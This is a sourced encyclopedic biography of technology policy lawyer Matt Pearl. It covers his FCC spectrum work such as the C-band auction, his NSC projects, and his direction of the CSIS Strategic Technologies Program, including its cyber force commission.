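# Matt Pearl: career in US technology policy and directorship of the CSIS Strategic Technologies Program

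## Education, posts and dates

Matt Pearl is an American lawyer who specialises in technology policy, especially the rules for radio spectrum. Since January 2025 he has directed the Strategic Technologies Program at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a nonprofit policy research organisation in Washington. Before that he worked for more than ten years at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the independent agency that regulates non-federal use of radio spectrum. He then worked on the staff of the National Security Council (NSC), the White House body that coordinates security policy across departments.

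Pearl's experience at both the FCC and the NSC matters because the two institutions often deal with competing demands for the same frequencies. Mobile operators want more of them for phone networks, and the armed forces already use many of them for radar and other systems. At the FCC, Pearl worked on opening frequencies to commercial use. He told the Senate in *America Offline* (Pearl, 2025) that his responsibilities at the NSC included electronic warfare and other security uses of spectrum.

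Several of the dates below are inferences, for reasons given further on.

| Post or degree | Dates |
|---|---|
| BA, Kalamazoo College | Year not public |
| JD, Yale Law School | 2010 |
| Law clerk to Judge Lawrence Kahn, then to Judge Harris Hartz | Probably 2010 to 2012 |
| FCC honors attorney, Broadband Division | Probably from autumn 2012 |
| FCC legal advisor | In post in February 2017 |
| FCC assistant bureau chief | In post in December 2020 |
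| FCC associate bureau chief | After December 2020 |
| NSC director for emerging technologies | Probably from late 2022 or the first half of 2023, until August 2024 |
| CSIS program director | From January 2025 |

### Spectrum and the agencies that manage it

Spectrum is the range of radio frequencies that phones, satellites, radar and other wireless systems use. A transmitter sends out energy at certain frequencies and a receiver tunes to them. If two transmitters within reach of one receiver use the same frequency at the same time, the receiver picks up both signals and may fail to separate out the intended one. Signals on neighbouring frequencies can also interfere, because transmitters leak a little energy outside their own band and receivers cannot filter out everything beyond theirs.

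Senator Maria Cantwell described one such case at the hearing where Pearl testified, recorded in the Senate Commerce Committee's *America Offline* (2025). In 2020 the FCC auctioned part of the C-band, frequencies around 3.7 to 4.2 gigahertz, for 5G. Aircraft altimeters use nearby spectrum, and by her account the fear of interference nearly led the aviation regulator to ground all flights. One precaution is a guard band, a strip of frequencies left empty between neighbours. After clearing the lower C-band, the FCC reserved the 20 megahertz from 3.98 to 4.0 gigahertz as a guard band in the contiguous United States.

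Most high-power users need a licence, and Congress has let the FCC auction licences since 1993. Low-power devices can often operate without one. Pearl traced unlicensed use to the 1930s, when the FCC opened unwanted "junk" bands to anyone whose equipment would not interfere with licensed users. Garage door openers and baby monitors began using these frequencies in the 1980s, and Wi-Fi and Bluetooth followed from the 1990s.

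The FCC regulates spectrum use by companies, broadcasters, local governments and other non-federal users. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, manages the frequencies that federal agencies use, including the military's. If a mobile operator wants a band in which the Air Force runs a radar, the FCC can't auction it until NTIA and the Air Force work out whether the radar can move, share the band or change. Since 2004, the law has allowed federal agencies to recover the costs of relocating or sharing.

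NSC staff bring departments together, draft common positions and refer disagreements to more senior officials, but the NSC does not itself issue licences or run radars. For example, according to the biography in IIoT Day's *Steven Kelly*, Kelly chaired the interagency committee on cyber policy as an NSC senior director for cybersecurity and emerging technology, on loan from the FBI. Pearl was a director, a rank normally one level below senior director, with a narrower set of subjects.

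### Yale and two federal courts

Pearl earned his bachelor's degree at Kalamazoo College, a liberal arts college in Michigan, according to Jenner & Block, the law firm where he now also holds a post. The firm does not give the year or subject. It lists him as a member of the bar in New York and the District of Columbia.

Pearl earned his law degree (JD) at Yale in 2010. According to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, he was a submissions editor of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*. Submissions editors help select manuscripts for a journal.

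Pearl then clerked for two federal judges, first Lawrence Kahn of the District Court for the Northern District of New York, a trial court, and then Harris Hartz of the Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit. A law clerk works for a single judge, researching cases and drafting memoranda and opinions. The second clerkship was closer preparation for regulatory work because federal appeals courts hear challenges to FCC orders. None of his biographies dates either clerkship, and the missing dates affect any estimate of how long he worked in government.

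### From honors attorney to associate bureau chief

Pearl spent his whole FCC career in the Wireless Telecommunications Bureau. The bureau develops and administers policy for domestic wireless services, except satellite communications, under the federal rule reproduced in the FCC's *Functions of the Bureau* (2021). It makes recommendations to the commissioners, who vote on the larger decisions, or acts for them under delegated authority. It also runs auctions and registers antenna towers. The FCC's *Wireless Telecommunications* put the number of licences it managed at nearly two million.

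He joined the bureau's Broadband Division as an honors attorney. The FCC described the honors program as two years of employment and training for people new to communications law. The division writes spectrum rules and administers several kinds of wireless licence, so a recruit there would have encountered both the bureau's rulemaking and its licensing early.

Pearl next became a legal advisor in the Office of the Bureau Chief, the small front office that directs the divisions. Legal advisors review the divisions' work and advise the bureau's leaders on it. The FCC's *Wireless Telecommunications Bureau* (2017), a staff chart dated 22 February, lists him as one of four legal advisors. The FCC's *Wireless Telecommunications Bureau* (2020), a chart dated 17 December, lists him as an assistant bureau chief, so he must have received his last title, associate bureau chief, after that date.

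These titles rise in rank from legal advisor to assistant chief, associate chief, deputy chief and chief. Colleagues moved up quickly in those years. Kari Hicks and Susan Mort were both legal advisors on the December 2020 chart, below Pearl, and the FCC (2023) named both as deputy chiefs two and a half years later.

The clearest description of Pearl's daily work is one the Berkman Klein Center published while he was an assistant chief. He contributed to rules on spectrum and auctions, helped review licence applications and oversee existing licences, and helped decide complaints and requests. Later biographies use stronger verbs. When CSIS (2025) announced his appointment, it said he had been responsible for "managing wireless policy" and had overseen many of the largest auctions and spectrum transitions in history. (A spectrum transition moves existing users out of a band, or makes them share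 it, to make room for others.) Promotion may explain part of the difference. But in December 2020 a bureau chief and four deputies ranked above him, and the commissioners ranked above them, so "overseeing" here means running the staff work, not making the final decisions.

His biographies also give different but compatible numbers of licences. PLI, a provider of continuing education for lawyers, wrote that he managed "many of" the bureau's nearly two million licences, and Jenner & Block wrote that he managed hundreds of thousands.

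Autumn 2012 is the best estimate of when Pearl joined the FCC, since no public source gives even the year. In July 2011 the FCC (2011) invited graduating law students and current judicial clerks to apply for the autumn 2012 class of its honors program. Pearl had graduated in 2010, so he could only have qualified as a clerk. Two clerkships of the customary one year each would have ended in the summer of 2012, just before that class started. A start in 2011 would have left only about a year for both clerkships. A start in autumn 2013 is too late, because he had left the bureau's leadership by July 2023 and every account that gives a figure credits him with at least ten years at the agency.

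### Mesh networks and online self-governance

Pearl was also a research affiliate of the Berkman Klein Center from 2014 until 2020, in a personal capacity and not as a representative of the FCC.

His main subject was mesh networks. On an ordinary mobile network every phone connects to a tower, and when the tower fails or overloads, two people on the same street can no longer reach each other by phone. In a mesh network the devices pass messages to one another. If one device drops out, the message can take another route, and a single device with an internet connection can serve all the others. The project at Harvard examined whether mesh networks could help the public and the emergency services communicate in a disaster, and what legal, technical and policy problems they would raise.

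The idea predates Pearl's involvement. Solow-Niederman, Tsai and colleagues prepared *Final Briefing Document* (2012) for a workshop Harvard held in March 2012 on whether makers of consumer devices could build mesh functions into them. The Berkman Center, as it was then called, pointed out that a first step needed no new technology, because homes, cafés and companies already run Wi-Fi access points, and many of these stay online when mobile towers are down or overloaded.

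Pearl's biographies list no publication of his own from before 2025, which is not surprising because much of a staff lawyer's writing appears under the agency's name. Heires (2015) quoted him on emergency communications in *The Rebirth of Mesh Networks*, an article in a trade magazine for risk managers. Pearl said that people who have lost every connection do not care about YouTube but do want to send a short text such as "I'm trapped in a building", and that mesh networks make this possible quickly and relatively easily.

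Other specialists in the same article were more skeptical. Mesh networks have little capacity for video and large files, delays can grow as the network does, and batteries run down. Vyas Sekar of Carnegie Mellon University expected them to remain a niche technology for disasters and for regions without infrastructure. Much of this doesn't contradict Pearl, who was talking about short texts in a disaster, one of the uses Sekar expected. Some experts raised a stronger objection, that mobile cellular base stations, although expensive, are a better tool for disasters than mesh. Range is also a problem, at least for phones. FireChat, an app that linked iPhones directly, formed networks reaching up to 200 feet, so a person under rubble would need another user close by.

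Through the affiliation, Pearl co-taught a session on legislative and regulatory advocacy at the centre's summer institute and joined the Metagovernance Project, a research group that builds tools to help online communities, such as forums and shared software projects, govern themselves. Most platforms let site administrators decide who makes and enforces the rules and how members can change them. The group, now called Metagov, supports work on alternatives, including "digital constitutions" and software for collective decisions.

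Pearl sat on the planning committee of the group's seminar, which invites researchers and practitioners to present their work. No dates for his membership have been published. The five committee members named in the Metagovernance Seminar's *Mini-workshop ft. updates from previous Metagov speakers* do not include him, so he was probably not a member throughout.

### The White House, and how the years add up

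Pearl went to the NSC directly from the FCC, according to a PLI biography written while he was at the NSC. There he worked on spectrum policy, 5G, connected devices, international technical standards, data security, the security of telecoms networks and Open RAN, an approach to mobile networks that lets operators combine equipment from different suppliers. CSIS also lists cloud computing, space governance and the security review of foreign investment. Two interagency groups carry out that review. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States examines foreign purchases of American businesses, and Team Telecom examines foreign stakes in telecoms licences. Pearl's best-known projects at the White House were a national spectrum strategy, a security label for connected devices and an international statement on 6G.

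Pearl's full title was director for emerging technologies and special advisor to the deputy national security advisor. Senator Ted Cruz shortened it at the hearing to "advisor to the National Security Council", which doesn't make clear that Pearl was on the council's staff.

The start date of his White House job is also missing. If he joined the FCC in autumn 2012 and stayed for more than ten years, he left no earlier than autumn 2022. The FCC did not include him when it announced the bureau's leadership on 20 July 2023. He most likely moved between those dates, which would give him between one and two years at the White House. The end date is firmer because both the International Institute of Communications' *Matt Pearl* and WIA, a trade association for wireless infrastructure, put his departure in August 2024.

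The totals given for Pearl's years of service differ because they cover different jobs. The International Institute of Communications credits him with "more than 14 years" in the federal government, and CSIS with "more than ten years at the FCC". Adding a year or two at the NSC brings the CSIS figure to about twelve, and his two federal clerkships account for the rest. The period from the summer or autumn of 2010 to August 2024 is almost exactly 14 years.

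Introducing Pearl at the February 2025 hearing, Cruz said he had "more than 15 years of government service", which is longer than the time since Pearl left law school. The number is too high unless Pearl held an earlier government job that his biographies leave out. Pearl told the senators that he had worked on spectrum for "nearly 15 years". Counting from his start at the FCC in 2012 gives between twelve and thirteen years, so his figure is right only if it includes his clerkships or his studies.

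Pearl's biographies mention no post between his departure from the White House and 21 January 2025, five months later, when CSIS announced that he had served "most recently" at the NSC. Axios (2025) repeated this in its column of job moves. The wording is accurate if he held no other post in between. If he returned to the FCC for those months, his federal service would total well over 14 years, but no source records a return.

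## Government projects: the C-band auction, the spectrum strategy, the device security label and the 6G principles

Pearl's biographies credit him with work on one very large project at the FCC, the reassignment of the lower C-band from satellites to 5G, and on three at the White House: the spectrum strategy and its accompanying presidential memorandum, the device security label and the 6G statement. Almost everything public about his part in them comes from Pearl, his employers or organisations that have hosted him, and their accounts differ. In January 2025 CSIS announced that he had "led" the White House projects. His current CSIS biography says he "helped lead" them, and Jenner & Block's *Matthew Pearl* says he had "a key role". The more modest versions fit better with how these policies were made, because FCC commissioners, a president, the Commerce Department and ten governments made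 the decisions. Official texts of this kind seldom name the staff who prepared them.

### Moving satellites out of the lower C-band

For decades satellite companies used the whole range from 3.7 to 4.2 gigahertz, mostly to deliver programmes to television and radio stations. Mobile operators wanted it for 5G because it is mid-band spectrum, the range from roughly 1 to 7 or 8 gigahertz, where signals travel fairly far and still carry a lot of data. In February 2020 the FCC's commissioners voted three to two to adopt *Expanding Flexible Use of the 3.7 to 4.2 GHz Band* (FCC, 2020), which confined the satellite services to the top 200 megahertz. That left 280 megahertz to auction and 20 megahertz as a guard band between the two uses.

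The satellite companies had until 5 December 2025 to move, but the FCC wanted the band sooner, so it offered them bonuses on top of their relocation costs. The bonuses came to as much as $9.7 billion, according to the Benton Institute's *FCC Expands Flexible Use of the C-band for 5G*. To earn them, the companies had to clear 120 megahertz in 46 areas by December 2021 and finish the whole move two years later, Telecompetitor reported. The auction winners had to pay both the costs and the bonuses before they could switch on their networks.

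The bonuses worked, though they drew harsh criticism at the time. *Upper C-band (3.98–4.2 GHz)* (FCC, 2026) records that all five eligible satellite operators accepted the faster schedule and met both deadlines, so the move was complete in 2023. Gaining those two years cost about 12 percent of what bidders offered for the licences.

The FCC divided the 280 megahertz into 14 blocks of 20 megahertz in each of 406 areas, for a total of 5,684 licences. In the first phase, from 8 December 2020 to 15 January 2021, bidders stated how many blocks they wanted in each area as the price rose each round, until demand no longer exceeded supply. In February the winners bid again for particular frequencies. The FCC's *Auction 107* lists 57 qualified bidders, 21 winners and gross bids of $81.17 billion. Discounts for small and rural bidders reduced that total by only about $54 million.

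Pearl told the Senate that the C-band auction was the largest spectrum auction in history and probably the largest auction of any kind. Based on the totals in his testimony, it raised more than a third of the FCC's revenue from 100 auctions since 1994. He credited "our efforts", meaning the FCC's. PLI described him as responsible for managing the C-band transition, and Jenner & Block wrote that he "directed" the FCC's work on it. Given his rank at the time, he can only have directed part of the staff work.

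### The altimeter dispute

A radio altimeter measures an aircraft's height by sending a weak signal downwards and picking up the reflection. Altimeters use 4.2 to 4.4 gigahertz, which starts 220 megahertz above the highest of the new 5G frequencies. For years the only signals in nearby frequencies were faint ones from satellites, so manufacturers had little reason to build in strong filters. A powerful 5G transmitter can swamp the reflection even across that gap. As the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explained in *Requirements for Interference-Tolerant Radio Altimeter Systems* (FAA, 2026), automatic landing systems rely on the altimeter to raise the nose and reduce power at the right moment, and a pilot may not notice a false reading in time.

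The FCC had heard warnings before the auction. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House transportation committee, wrote to the FCC's chairman in November 2019, urging him to reconsider it. The FAA sent a letter through NTIA, which did not pass it on, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Communication Breakdown*. The FAA had also not responded when the FCC asked for public comments in 2018.

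In December 2021, with 5G service about to start, the FAA barred aircraft from certain low-visibility landings wherever it had identified 5G interference. AT&T and Verizon postponed their launches twice and then agreed to keep some towers near airports switched off, as Next TV's *Lawmakers Lay Into Agencies, Telecoms Over C-Band Aviation Interference Issues* reported. The FAA later extended the landing limits to the whole contiguous United States for aircraft with altimeters vulnerable to interference, and from February 2024 it required airlines to have resistant altimeters. It set out this history in *Airworthiness Directives; Transport and Commuter Category Airplanes* (FAA, 2026).

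People in the two industries still disagree about who was at fault. Spectrum groups told Congress that the alarm rested on "no empirical evidence" and that any interference would be cheap to fix, according to Next TV's *Spectrum Groups*. In *Filling Gaps in US Spectrum Allocation* (2023), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, put more of the blame on poor coordination between the FCC and the FAA, both on timing and on technical information about altimeters.

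Later decisions support the FAA's engineering case. The agency maintains that the altimeters now in aircraft could not withstand 5G signals at the full limits of the 2020 rules, and that flights are safe because all 21 licence holders promised to stay below those limits until January 2028. In July 2026 the FCC also tightened the limit on how much power C-band transmitters may leak into the altimeter band, from −13 to −46 decibel-milliwatts per megahertz, a reduction by a factor of about 2,000. The operators' equipment may already have leaked far less than the old rule allowed.

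The 2020 transition has nonetheless become the model for the next one. The FCC plans to auction another 160 megahertz just above the first 280, and will again have the winners pay satellite companies to move. LexBlog's *FCC Adopts Upper C-Band Auction Framework, Seeks Comment on Bidding Procedures* (2026) gives a tentative opening date of 27 April 2027. This time the FCC and the FAA prepared their rules together. Airlines must install new altimeters by 30 December 2030, one day before 5G service can begin in the new frequencies, and most other aircraft have until October 2034. The FAA estimates the cost at $4.8 billion to $7.1 billion, and the auction winners will cover most of it through rebates.

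Pearl's biographies list several other transitions. The auction of 3.45 to 3.55 gigahertz, a band that military radars use, ended in January 2022 with $22.5 billion in gross bids, according to an FCC notice (2022). The FCC let commercial users share the 3.5 gigahertz band with Navy radars instead of moving the radars out. It also opened several millimeter-wave bands, very high frequencies that carry a lot of data over short distances. NASA and the weather agency NOAA objected that 5G in one of these bands, at 24 gigahertz, could spoil satellite measurements of water vapour, which forecasters need. The FCC still auctioned the band in 2019, and an international conference adopted stricter interference limits later that year, SpaceNews reported.

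### The spectrum strategy and the presidential memorandum

In both the 24 gigahertz and altimeter disputes, a federal agency objected to an FCC plan. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reported in 2021 that there was no clear process for handling such disagreements. President Biden created one on 13 November 2023 with a memorandum published in the Federal Register as *Modernizing United States Spectrum Policy and Establishing a National Spectrum Strategy* (2023).

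Under the memorandum, NTIA first collects the agencies' views, answers them in writing and presents a single position to the FCC. If an agency still objects, NTIA notifies the FCC and asks the commerce secretary and the head of that agency to find a solution. If they fail, NTIA must send the dispute to the president's national security and economic advisers within 90 days, or the agency can do so itself. The advisers settle it through the NSC's usual process.

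After the FCC has acted, an agency that discovers an unforeseen risk of interference has 45 days to bring evidence to NTIA and explain why it cannot solve the problem itself. If NTIA finds the evidence persuasive, it must take the matter to the FCC within 60 days of the agency's request. Otherwise, the agency can take the dispute to the White House.

If these rules had existed in 2020, NTIA would have had to reply in writing to the FAA's concerns, and the FAA could have appealed to officials above NTIA. However, the FCC is independent, so the White House can decide what the executive branch tells the commissioners but not how they vote.

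Pearl's claim to a leading role is stronger for the memorandum than for the strategy. The memorandum came from the White House and gave the final say in disputes to the officials whom NSC staff serve, whereas the Commerce Department wrote the strategy through NTIA. In February 2025 Pearl urged the new administration to set up "an escalation process" for spectrum disputes, although the memorandum had created one 15 months earlier, so he may not have expected that process to last.

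The memorandum required the strategy to identify at least 1,500 megahertz of spectrum for study. NTIA identified 2,786 megahertz in five bands, according to *Biden-Harris Administration Launches National Spectrum Strategy*. The studies were to determine whether new users could operate in each band, either alone or alongside existing users. In June 2026, GAO reported in *Spectrum Management* what had happened to the studies (GAO, 2026).

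| Band (gigahertz) | Width (megahertz) | Status in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1–3.45 | 350 | Study stopped; Congress excluded the band from auction |
| 5.03–5.091 | 61 | No completed study |
| 7.125–8.4 | 1,275 | Study stopped; Congress excluded 7.4–8.4; a new study of the rest is due in December 2026 |
| 18.1–18.6 | 500 | Study finished in early 2025 |
| 37.0–37.6 | 600 | Study finished in October 2024 |

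Critics noticed at once that the strategy provided no new frequencies. The law firm Akin Gump pointed out in *Biden Administration Releases Its National Spectrum Strategy* (2023) that the strategy proposed only studies, not the reallocation of any band. Weissberger (2023) warned in *U.S. Launches National Spectrum Strategy and Industry Reacts* that the studies "could go either way".

The criticism is accurate, but the administration had few quicker options. The FCC's power to hold auctions had lapsed that March. The military also runs more than 120 kinds of radar between 3.1 and 3.45 gigahertz, and the government could not responsibly sell those frequencies without first working out how a sale would affect the radars.

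The strategy's larger weakness was that it did not last beyond a change of government. In July 2025 Congress restored the auctions but excluded 1,350 of the 2,786 megahertz from them, almost half of the total and four-fifths of the mid-band part, which mobile operators wanted most. NTIA officials told GAO that the strategy is no longer active and its remaining studies have been discontinued. Work on other bands continues under the 2025 law and a memorandum that President Trump issued that December. GAO also faulted the completed study at 37 gigahertz because the Defense Department and NTIA did it without a documented plan or formal process.

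### The Cyber Trust Mark

Someone buying a baby monitor or home camera can compare prices and picture quality but has almost no way to tell how easily a stranger could hack it. Manufacturers therefore gain little from spending money on security. The US Cyber Trust Mark is meant to change that with a label similar to Energy Star, the government's mark for energy-efficient appliances.

The label is voluntary and covers wireless consumer products. The FCC adopted the framework in March 2024 and based the criteria on work by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. A product should, for example, protect the data it stores and sends, restrict who can change its settings, and receive software updates securely. An accredited laboratory tests the product, and a private company called a label administrator decides whether it may carry the label. Shoppers can scan a code beside the logo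 to find out, among other things, how long the manufacturer will supply security updates.

The FCC oversees the program, and a lead administrator coordinates the other label administrators. The FCC chose UL Solutions, a large American product-testing company, as lead administrator and conditionally approved 11 administrators, according to an FCC notice (2026). In June 2025 the FCC paused the program over UL's joint venture with a Chinese firm and its test sites in China. Broadband Breakfast reported in *FCC Looking for New Cyber Trust Mark Administrator* (2026) that UL withdrew on 19 December. The certification arm of CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, had already left in August.

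Anne Neuberger defended UL. She was Biden's deputy national security advisor for cybersecurity and emerging technology, and so very probably the deputy whom Pearl advised. According to Nextgov/FCW's *UL Solutions withdraws as lead admin for FCC cyber label program* (2026), she argued that the FCC could require UL to test outside China and that using UL was the quickest way to improve security. Her proposal would have addressed the test sites but not the joint venture.

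After UL left, a telecoms lawyer told Cybersecurity Dive that the program's future was doubtful unless the FCC's chairman made it a priority. The FCC (2026) revived the program on 13 April 2026, choosing the ioXt Alliance, an industry group for device security, as the new lead administrator. But more than two years after adopting the framework, the agency still had to finalise how the program would work, and manufacturers were still waiting to use the mark.

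Pearl had little to do with these troubles. He left the White House in August 2024, a month before the FCC invited companies to apply as administrators. He contributed to the program's design and to the agreement among agencies to pursue it, though the FCC wrote and adopted the rules.

### The 6G principles

Technical standards determine most of how a mobile network works, and companies negotiate them years before compatible phones go on sale. Several Western governments addressed 5G security only after the Chinese company Huawei had become a major supplier, and some then had to order operators to remove its equipment. The United States tried to secure its partners' support earlier for 6G, the generation of networks expected around 2030.

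On 26 February 2024 ten governments issued a joint statement, which NTIA published as *Joint Statement Endorsing Principles for 6G* (NTIA, 2024). They were the United States, Australia, Canada, the Czech Republic, Finland, France, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Germany and India did not sign. The signatories included the home countries of Nokia, Ericsson and Samsung, the main alternatives to Chinese network suppliers.

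In Converge Digest's *Joint Statement Endorsing Principles for 6G* (2024), the governments endorsed 6G technology that helps them protect national security and called for developers with systematic approaches to cybersecurity. They also wanted industry to lead in writing standards through an open, international process, and equipment from different suppliers to work together in networks. Other principles covered privacy, affordability, energy use and the efficient use of spectrum. The statement did not commit anyone to spend money, exclude a supplier or meet a deadline. Officials and companies were likely to use it as common language in the standards negotiations.

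CSIS credits Pearl with leading the initiative on the 6G principles. Finland's government described the United States as the leader of the effort, according to IEU Monitoring (2024). This supports his biographies' account of the American role but does not show who within the US government did the work. The State Department and NTIA also handle international telecoms policy, and each of the other nine governments had to agree to the text.

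The Global Coalition on Telecoms (2026), a group of seven governments, has since issued more specific principles on what its members expect from industry on the security and resilience of 6G. All seven signed the 2024 statement. France, South Korea and the Czech Republic are not members. In October 2025, research alliances from several countries, including India, had adopted a declaration with a similar title in New Delhi (5G PPP, 2025). Whether any of this changes the technology will depend on the 6G standards, which are unfinished.

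### Foreign investment and cloud partnerships

Pearl's work on foreign investment reviews is harder to trace because his CSIS biography does not name any transaction he worked on. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States must by law keep the information companies file confidential, so outsiders cannot assess his influence on particular cases. CSIS also credits him with leading "cloud and telecommunications partnerships" between the United States and other countries, but does not name the countries or the agreements.

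## Directing the Strategic Technologies Program

CSIS named Pearl director of the program on 21 January 2025. Navin Girishankar, president of the think tank's new Economic Security and Technology Department, said in the announcement that economic security policy requires an understanding of technology, markets and geopolitics, as well as experience of how governments make and carry out policy. He said Pearl had all of these.

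Pearl's program is one unit of the department, which studies how the United States and its partners can keep their economic and technological advantages. CSIS assigned him cybersecurity, privacy and surveillance, data centres, telecoms networks, space commerce, digital assets and quantum computing. AI was not among these subjects, although much of the program's later work has involved it. Pearl had covered many of these fields in his government posts, but his biographies list no earlier work on quantum computing or digital assets.

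### Succeeding James Lewis

Pearl succeeded James Lewis, who was both the program's director and a senior vice president of CSIS. Girishankar credited Lewis with several decades of contributions to CSIS and the country. Lewis stayed on as a non-resident senior adviser to the department, and in July 2025 he and Pearl contributed to a commentary on the Trump administration's AI plan.

Under Lewis, the program already argued for moving spectrum from government to commercial use. He made the case in CSIS's *America's Spectrum Gamble*, written while Congress was considering a spectrum bill in 2024. Manufacturers build network equipment for the frequencies that most countries use. Lewis reasoned that if the United States keeps those frequencies for its own agencies, American companies will sell into a smaller market and Huawei will gain from the larger one. By his count, government users held about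 60 percent of American mid-band spectrum, and licensed commercial users held 5 percent.

Lewis also ranked the United States thirteenth of 15 industrial countries in licensed mid-band spectrum, with 270 megahertz compared with an average of 355. The American figure looks too low, since the lower C-band auction alone had supplied more than that.

Under his proposal, "Auction now, share later", the government would auction federal frequencies immediately, and the companies that wanted them would help pay for research into dynamic sharing, which lets several users work in one band without interfering with each other. He did not expect that technology to be ready for wide use before the end of the decade. In CSIS's *Spectrum Allocations and Twenty-First-Century National Security*, he urged Congress to renew the FCC's auction authority and spend some of the proceeds on military research and on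 removing Huawei equipment from American networks. In response to the military's objections, he pointed out that its forces abroad must already operate in countries that have given these frequencies to mobile operators.

Pearl therefore inherited a program with a settled position on spectrum, and his own testimony and articles continue it.

### Staff, events and the podcast

CSIS lists four resident staff for the program: Pearl, deputy director Lauryn Williams, associate fellow Taylar Rajic and program coordinator Kuhu Badgi. Another 16 experts are non-resident affiliates, and some of them write reports for the program. Williams came from the Pentagon, where she was chief of staff to the official in charge of industrial base policy. She had also worked for the White House's national cyber director.

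In mid-2025 the program published work on South Korea's cyber defences, North Korean hackers' use of third countries, and AI in warfare. Its public events in 2026 leaned towards AI and infrastructure. Pearl's CSIS profile lists two on data centres in June, one on AI and cyber defence in July, and one on economic and energy security with Japan in September. On 5 November the program hosted *Antitrust and National Security*, a webcast on whether antitrust enforcement helps or hinders national security.

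Pearl and Williams also appear on the program's podcast, "Cache Me If You Can". In CSIS's *The Future of Intelligence*, they talked to Melissa Stone, a retired brigadier general, about how AI is changing intelligence work. Journalists regularly quote Pearl. The *Financial Times*, for example, quoted him in a March 2026 article on Iranian strikes on Amazon data centres.

On 13 October, CSIS (2026) announced the arrival of Chris Fall as the department's new vice president. Pearl was still the program's director as of September 2026, according to his profile, whose newest entry is the Japan event on 24 September.

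### Planning a cyber service

The program's most ambitious project under Pearl is probably a plan for a new branch of the American military. Since 1986 the armed forces have divided their work between services such as the Army and Navy, which recruit, train and equip people, and combatant commands, which direct them in operations. Cyber Command, created in 2010, directs cyber operations, but no single service supplies its people. The Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps each train some of them.

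Critics of this arrangement say that every service puts its own domain first. As a result, said Mark Montgomery, a retired rear admiral at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), another Washington think tank, the services do not recruit for coding skills, pay different amounts to people with the same qualifications, and produce too few operators at the highest skill level (FDD press call, *Findings of the Commission on Cyber Force Generation*, 2026). Cyber Command cannot fix this itself, according to Joshua Stiefel, a former congressional staffer. Its commander has had authority over bonuses and assignments since 2017, but the law requires coordination with the service chiefs, and in practice no commander has been able to use that authority.

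Congress asked the National Academies to study whether cyberspace needs its own military service. The Commission on Cyber Force Generation, which CSIS (2025) launched with an FDD project on 4 August 2025, instead assumed that the president had already ordered a cyber force and asked how to build one. Stiefel told Task & Purpose's *Officers only* that the Space Force's founders had to start building without an architect or a sketch, and he wanted to avoid repeating that. The commission's report is therefore a plan for a service and offers little independent evidence that the country needs one.

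Stiefel and Edward Cardon, a former head of Army Cyber Command, chaired the commission. Its 17 members included a former chief of naval operations, a former deputy director of the National Security Agency (NSA) and several technology executives. Five senior advisers assisted them. CSIS's *Commission on U.S. Cyber Force Generation* lists nine funders, and some members had ties to them. Stiefel is a vice president of Second Front, Joe Lin runs Twenty, and Rye Barcott runs With Honor. All three organisations or their affiliates helped pay for the work. Technology companies could win contracts from a new service, so the overlap is relevant even if it did not change the findings.

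The commission published its report on 3 June 2026, after ten months of work. The main recommendations, as summarised by the Congressional Research Service's *Analysis of a Potential Cyber Military Service* (2026) and in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Push for Separate ‘Cyber Force’ Builds, but Questions Remain*, were these:

| Question | The commission's answer |
|---|---|
| Size | 20,000 active-duty personnel, 3,500 to 5,000 in a Cyber National Guard and about 6,000 civilians |
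| Ranks | Commissioned and warrant officers only |
| Tasks | Offensive and defensive cyber operations; the other services keep running their own networks |
| Time to a first working force | 12 to 18 months |
| Start-up cost | $10 billion to $11 billion |
| Place in the Pentagon | Under the Army or in a new department; no agreed choice |

The proposal for an officers-only force drew the most attention. Cyber operators take about ten years to become fully proficient, roughly as long as fighter pilots, and many enlisted operators already do the work of technical experts and leaders. The commission would make these operators warrant officers, a rank for specialists, so they could be promoted without giving up technical work for management. The members disagreed about where to put the service. Placing it under the Army would be quicker and cheaper, but some feared that a force of 20,000 would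 get little attention there.

Stiefel said the start-up cost was "not new money" because the services already spend it. The Pentagon requested $7.7 billion for cyber operations in fiscal 2027, and the services spend about $2.8 billion on cyber personnel, for a total of $10.5 billion, which matches the start-up cost. But $4.1 billion of the request is for Cyber Command, which would still have operations to pay for, and the NSA receives part of the rest. The commission also estimated the annual running cost at about $20 billion, nearly twice the spending Stiefel counted.

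Two former heads of Cyber Command, Timothy Haugh and Paul Nakasone, oppose creating a military cyber service now. They testified to the National Academies in November 2025, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Former CYBERCOM Commanders Urge Caution on Push for New Military Cyber Service*. Both wanted to allow time for CYBERCOM 2.0 to work, a set of reforms that gives the command more control over staffing, equipment and training, including all advanced training. Haugh argued that the reforms would produce results sooner and at less cost than a reorganisation, and that a future service would need them anyway. Nakasone feared a new bureaucracy, but he agreed with much of the commission's diagnosis and recalled that he could not get the services to train people to the standard he needed.

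Haugh also doubted that anyone could clearly define what a cyber service would be responsible for. The Space Force is responsible for whatever operates above a certain altitude, but the Pentagon has 15,000 networks and 225,000 people in cyber jobs of some kind. A service that had to defend all those networks might neglect combat operations. The commission largely avoided this problem by leaving the networks to the existing services.

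Its plan is harder to reconcile with the point, made by Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, that adversaries increasingly cut their military networks off from the internet, so attackers have to get close. The Air Force's EA-37 jamming aircraft already transmits cyber attacks along with its jamming signals. Specialists in a separate service would still have to work aboard other services' aircraft and ships, and the Congressional Research Service lists delays in getting cyber support to those units as a possible drawback of creating one.

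Later in June, the Senate Armed Services Committee voted 14 to 13 against an amendment by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand to create a cyber force. According to The Record's *Cyber Force not included in Senate defense policy roadmap*, opponents mainly argued that Congress should wait for the National Academies study, then due later in 2026. Four Republicans voted for the amendment, which observers widely believed reflected the commission's proposals.

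Pearl was one of the commission's three co-directors, with Williams and Rajic, and did not sit as a commissioner. Williams told reporters that he and Rajic led the daily work on the CSIS side. CSIS credits Pearl and five others with the report. He therefore shares responsibility for the text, but it was the commissioners who endorsed particular ideas, such as dropping enlisted ranks.

### AI for cyber defenders

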